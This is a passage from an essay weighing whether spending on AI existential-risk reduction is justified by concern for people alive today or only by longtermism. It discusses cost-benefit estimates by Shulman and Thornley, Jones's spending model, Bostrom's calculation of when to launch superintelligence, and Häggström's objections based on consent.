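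The estimates are also too high because Lifland used Ord's risk for the whole century, although few people now alive will still be living near its end. This objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. If the danger falls mostly within the next few years, as Christiano thinks, nearly everyone it threatens is already alive, but the money also has less time to reduce the risk.

Where animal welfare ranks depends on how much a chicken matters compared with a person. Lifland's $450 came from an estimate that weighs animals by their number of neurons. A reader called that about the most pessimistic plausible choice, arguing that chickens respond to the suffering of factory farms much as people would. The reader thought work against factory farming could plausibly be 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than work on existential risk. Another reader had estimated that campaigns for companies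 to treat chickens better do 10,000 times as much good as GiveWell's charities, but admitted that most people would think this gives chickens too much weight.

However, a donor who counts only beings that exist today can't use most of these figures. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and the campaigns improve conditions for later flocks, so they help almost no chickens that are alive when the donor gives. Bednets mostly avoid this problem, because GiveWell's charities tend to spend donations within a year or two and most of the children they protect have already been born. For this donor, bednets are therefore the main rival to AI. Donors who do count future animals have a different difficulty, because human extinction would also end factory farming. One reader thought this meant that only longtermism could justify work on existential risk while factory farms exist. But farming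 also destroys the habitats of wild animals, many of which may have bad lives, and Lewis thought the estimates were too unstable to show even whether the total effect was good or bad.

### Alexander's reply to the numbers

Alexander replied under Lifland's post that he struggled to see what question anyone could use the numbers to answer. He argued that an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't consult a cost-effectiveness table. The effective altruism movement wasn't following one either, since it was spending more on global health than on animals and AI combined. A perfect philosopher would have to settle a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether the end of all animal suffering makes extinction less bad, before longtermism became the deciding one. Alexander also asked what ranking AI first would mean in practice. It might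 mean putting all the movement's money into AI until the easy opportunities ran out, but funders already said they had trouble finding new projects, so perhaps that point had come.

He is right about the ordinary person, but this supports only the modest claim that AI deserves concern. Donors have to choose between causes. One reader answered that the question was how Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, should spend his money. Lifland was thinking of people deciding on a career, and felt it would be somewhat dishonest to recruit them with an argument about living people if that argument didn't clearly put AI first. He also said it would be very surprising if counting future people made no difference to how much a funder should pay to reduce the risk. Lifland replied to Alexander's list of awkward questions that, if so many of them could overturn a short-term ranking, that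 was a reason to mention the long term, which might outweigh them all. That may be so, but it doesn't support putting AI first for the sake of living people.

### What a government should pay

Governments spend far more to save a life than GiveWell's charities do, so spending on AI risk is much easier to justify by government standards. In his 2021 interview, Shulman used a figure of $4 million per American life, which values the whole population at about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction over the century is one in six, as Ord estimated for all causes together, then reducing that risk by 1% of its current level is worth $2.2 trillion to Americans alone, and Shulman expected the reduction to cost far less.

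Shulman and Thornley argue more carefully in their later paper. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they project would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a disaster, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

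They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, which gives a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share is $517 billion, still well above the cost.

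The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the decade might go, and they think 0.5 points is more likely.

But very little of this package concerns AI. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, some $300 billion is for pandemics, while AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion". The pandemic measures would be worth having even if no future threat were worse than COVID-19. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part were useless.

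Shulman and Thornley don't test the AI part separately, but their figures make it possible. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. Counting only Americans now alive, the threshold is about 0.0019 points. Both thresholds use Shulman and Thornley's lowest value for a life and highest discount rate, so the spending is very easy to justify for anyone who thinks the risk is real and that research can reduce it at all.

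Passing this test doesn't make AI the top priority. A programme that only just broke even would save about 77,000 people worldwide at $130,000 each, 26 times GiveWell's cost per life saved. Funding it would make sense for the US government but not for a donor who could buy bednets instead. Lifland had made the same objection to Shulman's interview, arguing that effective altruists should compare their options with the best ways of doing good anywhere in the world.

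Thornley himself accepts this. He wrote on the forum that the more optimistic calculations in the paper imply a cost of about $9,000 per living person saved, and that the same money could save about two people from malaria or reduce the suffering of some 12.6 million shrimp. He concluded that global health or animal welfare is the better choice if future people don't matter. A reader called this clearly wrong, arguing that even if reducing existential risk by one percentage point took as much money as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion today, it would cost only $325 per life. Thornley conceded that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based", because there is so little evidence about how much a given effort reduces the risk. His $9,000 figure also comes from a package that is mostly about pandemics, so it is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

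Ord disputed their claim that the longtermist argument would demand extreme sacrifices. He pointed out that longtermists can accept limits on what a government may force people to give up, just as people who believe that foreigners matter equally can. He proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps one day to 1 per cent of everything it produces. They answered that they had meant only the best-known argument, which rests on the vast number of possible future lives. Milder versions might not demand too much, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction $1 billion has to buy.

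Concern for living people can demand more than Ord does. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, models an average American who can give up some consumption to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. American officials value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. With a 1 per cent risk and an η of only 0.01, s is about 1.8 per cent of income.

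Jones, an economist at Stanford, then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, placing no value on future generations. The best level of spending averaged just over 8 per cent of GDP a year. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and his model suggests at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about his paper, puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). It also notes that GiveWell's charities save lives for about 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones uses.

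In about a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was negligible or the money did too little to reduce it. In his main case, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. By his rough formula, if spending were only a fifth as effective, no spending would be worthwhile.

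## Where concern for living people and concern for the future recommend different actions

It would be odd if counting trillions of possible future people always led to the same recommendations as counting only the 8 billion alive today. This is why Lifland found the present-people argument a little too convenient. People who already work on AI risk for the sake of the future have a motive to stop checking once they find that the same work is also best for people alive today.

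There is an innocent explanation, though, for why people concerned about the living and people concerned about the future favour the same measures. Both want to prevent the same event, and the world has done so little to prevent it that the cheapest measures look good to both. Shulman and Thornley add that each measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so that the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same research cuts it by only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a government that did everything cost-benefit analysis justifies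 would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

This explains much of the agreement about which safety measures to fund. It has much less bearing on how fast to build AI, where the two views disagree most.

### Survivors, shelters and bad values

The two concerns also recommend somewhat different priorities within safety spending. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent. Someone who cares about living people will mostly look at the first number, since such a war could kill billions. A longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics, although a nuclear war could also leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes.

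Shelters are a clearer case. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects, and their main example is refuges whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge for 10,000 people would save almost none of the 8 billion, yet it might prevent extinction. They suggest that governments pay for refuges only as far as citizens are willing to. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, that would come to $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive ones. (Refuges make more sense against a pandemic than against a hostile AI that could go looking for the survivors.)

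The two views also differ on how long safety has to last. A method that kept AI under control for eighty years and then failed would protect nearly everyone now alive but do almost nothing for the long-term future. This difference shrinks if AI greatly extends lifespans, because people alive today would then have a personal stake in the next few centuries.

AI might also do exactly what its owners want, and they might use it to lock in poor values forever. MacAskill, commenting on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, said he thought a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. He gave it as an example of what people would neglect if they cared only about extinction. If the result is a tyranny, living people also have strong reason to fear it. But a rich and comfortable society that was permanently indifferent to animals might suit most of them well enough.

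### MacAskill's warning

MacAskill worried that people recruited by the present-people argument might take up the opposite cause and become accelerationists, who want advanced AI as soon as possible. They might do this if they think the risk is small compared with what AI could do for them, including, as he put it, "a digital immortality of bliss". He said accelerationism was already a common view in Silicon Valley.

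Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers that humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Shulman and Thornley mention the same conflict when they list the burdens that a strong longtermist policy would place on present citizens. One is very cautious regulation of technology, which might deprive them of cures for diseases.

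Bostrom then worked the argument out at length. This surprised people, because his earlier papers on the vast number of possible future lives had done much to establish longtermism.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

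Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is better than 40 as long as:

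x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. The general rule also allows for life getting better:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and q₀ are the yearly death rate and quality of life before a successful launch, and m₁ and q₁ are the same quantities after it. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m₁ ÷ m₀ is 40/1,400 in the first example. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 20-year example would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

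The 97 per cent figure got a lot of attention, but it compares launching now with never launching, and nobody has to choose between those two. Bostrom's other models allow people to wait while safety research brings the risk down. The cost of waiting is that people go on dying. If research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

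p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and p is about 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would raise the chance of success by roughly the same proportion as the share of people who would die during the year. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, it takes 9.4 years to get there.

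Slower research can make a shorter delay better. If the risk starts at the same 50 per cent, the best delay is about four years when research halves the risk every year, but zero when research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, because most people would die before waiting made much difference.

Bostrom then discounts future life. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, the distant centuries lose most of their value, which favours waiting longer. When life after the launch is much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life sooner. He also allows for additional years adding less and less value. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. On the curve Bostrom uses, doubling the amount of life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so accepting the flip would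 reduce expected value.

The table below shows Bostrom's results for research that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
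| Life is twice as good afterwards | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own assumptions. If people die at a constant rate and have 40 years left on average, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, the best time to launch in the simplest timing model is when the risk falls to about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the right figure is somewhere in between, but someone who starts with a 20 per cent risk should still wait several years instead of eight months.

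A longtermist can use the same formula but measure the harm from waiting differently. Individual deaths matter much less to the total, and the main danger of delay is that something else destroys humanity first. If that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, slightly more than Ord's estimates imply, and research cuts the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, the longtermist should launch when the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about 38 years, compared with the 9.4 years in Bostrom's table. The longtermist would therefore support a twenty-year ban, while someone concerned only with living people would oppose it, even if they agreed about every fact.

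Bostrom advises moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the real system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. A pause at that stage therefore improves safety more than the same pause earlier. In many of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier stage to get there. He also notes that a pause could go wrong by coming too early, pushing the work into less careful countries, or turning into a permanent ban.

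He says none of this implies support for a particular policy. In the discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as the view he endorses all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth examining separately.

### The replies

The harshest reply came from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and treats Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people as a way of denying responsibility for the conclusion. He argues that Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for a later paper that might never appear. He also thinks the calculation misrepresents what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent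 chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

A serious problem for the model is that Bostrom took his curve for the diminishing value of life from health economics, which studies choices about lifespans people can have now. The curve may be a poor guide to how much people would value living past the age of 1,300.

On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He argues in the paper that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, love for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry, and the two might roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world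 not to end belonged in a separate analysis that included future generations. That seems wrong, because people alive now have this wish. If it is bad for people when what they care about most is destroyed, a calculation on behalf of existing people should include that harm.

It is unclear how much people care about humanity's future. One reader insisted that they care a great deal, while another pointed to falling birth rates and to how little governments do for later generations. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people therefore seem to care once they think about it, but Bostrom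 has a point that they don't usually act like longtermists.

Another reader pointed out that, by this arithmetic, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but it leaves survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to judge killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were the same. That is fair, but it relies on a moral distinction that none of his models include.

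Living people might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom grants that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. DaystarEld, a LessWrong commenter, complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. Bostrom gave no probability in his reply. He said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late.

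Some readers welcomed the paper. One, who would go further than Bostrom, wrote that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that people worried about AI risk avoid admitting this. This reader rejected longtermism because it makes everyone now alive count for almost nothing, but conceded that the case for accelerating AI depends largely on the risk being low.

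### Risks that people have not agreed to

Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to surgery. Patients normally agree to surgery, but in his comparison a few companies or governments would operate on everyone in the world, including people who had said no. He calculates how many years of life people would gain. Under common-sense morality, though, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably add years to the patient's life.

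Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The example is somewhat unfair to AI developers, who hope to deliver far more than five minutes. Unlike the developers, though, the driver asks the people who would be put at risk.

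Häggström recognises that consent can't work for AI as it does in medicine. If every person had a veto, no large project that put others at risk could go ahead, but any weaker rule exposes some people to a danger they refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

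A company that exposed everybody to a one-in-five chance of death without asking would wrong them, even if it raised their life expectancy. That judgement doesn't depend on future generations, so there is still a case for caution without longtermism, at least for risks as high as those in Bostrom's table. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but has come to think it an "impractical detour", given that AI might kill us all by 2030. He argues from concern for living people, as an accelerationist might, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

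But the restriction lasts only as long as people refuse the risk. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. An informed majority might one day vote to accept a 5 per cent risk. A longtermist would still object on behalf of future people, who have no vote and would never be born if the launch went wrong.

Some people whom AI could have saved would die during a delay. One of Bostrom's readers argued that failing to save them isn't the same as harming them, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. A supporter of Bostrom replied that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. That is a good answer if the operation endangers only the patient, but ordinary morality lets us stop a surgeon whose operation might also kill everyone in the town, even though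 the patient will die.

It is harder to object to imposing a risk on people without their consent when the risk is small. We let people drive cars and fly planes over our houses without asking everyone they might endanger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström says only that his own limit is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since 35 releases at 2 per cent each would make extinction more likely than not.

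Suppose that research has brought the total risk down to 1 per cent, and that removing the rest would take ten more years. Launching now means 80 million expected deaths. Waiting means about 620 million deaths at the current rate. Superintelligence might have prevented most of those, though perhaps not quickly, since new treatments need trials and take time to reach everyone. But if it prevented even a quarter of them, launching now would save more lives than waiting. A longtermist would probably still wait. Someone who cares only about people now alive would need a very strict rule against imposing risk to justify waiting.
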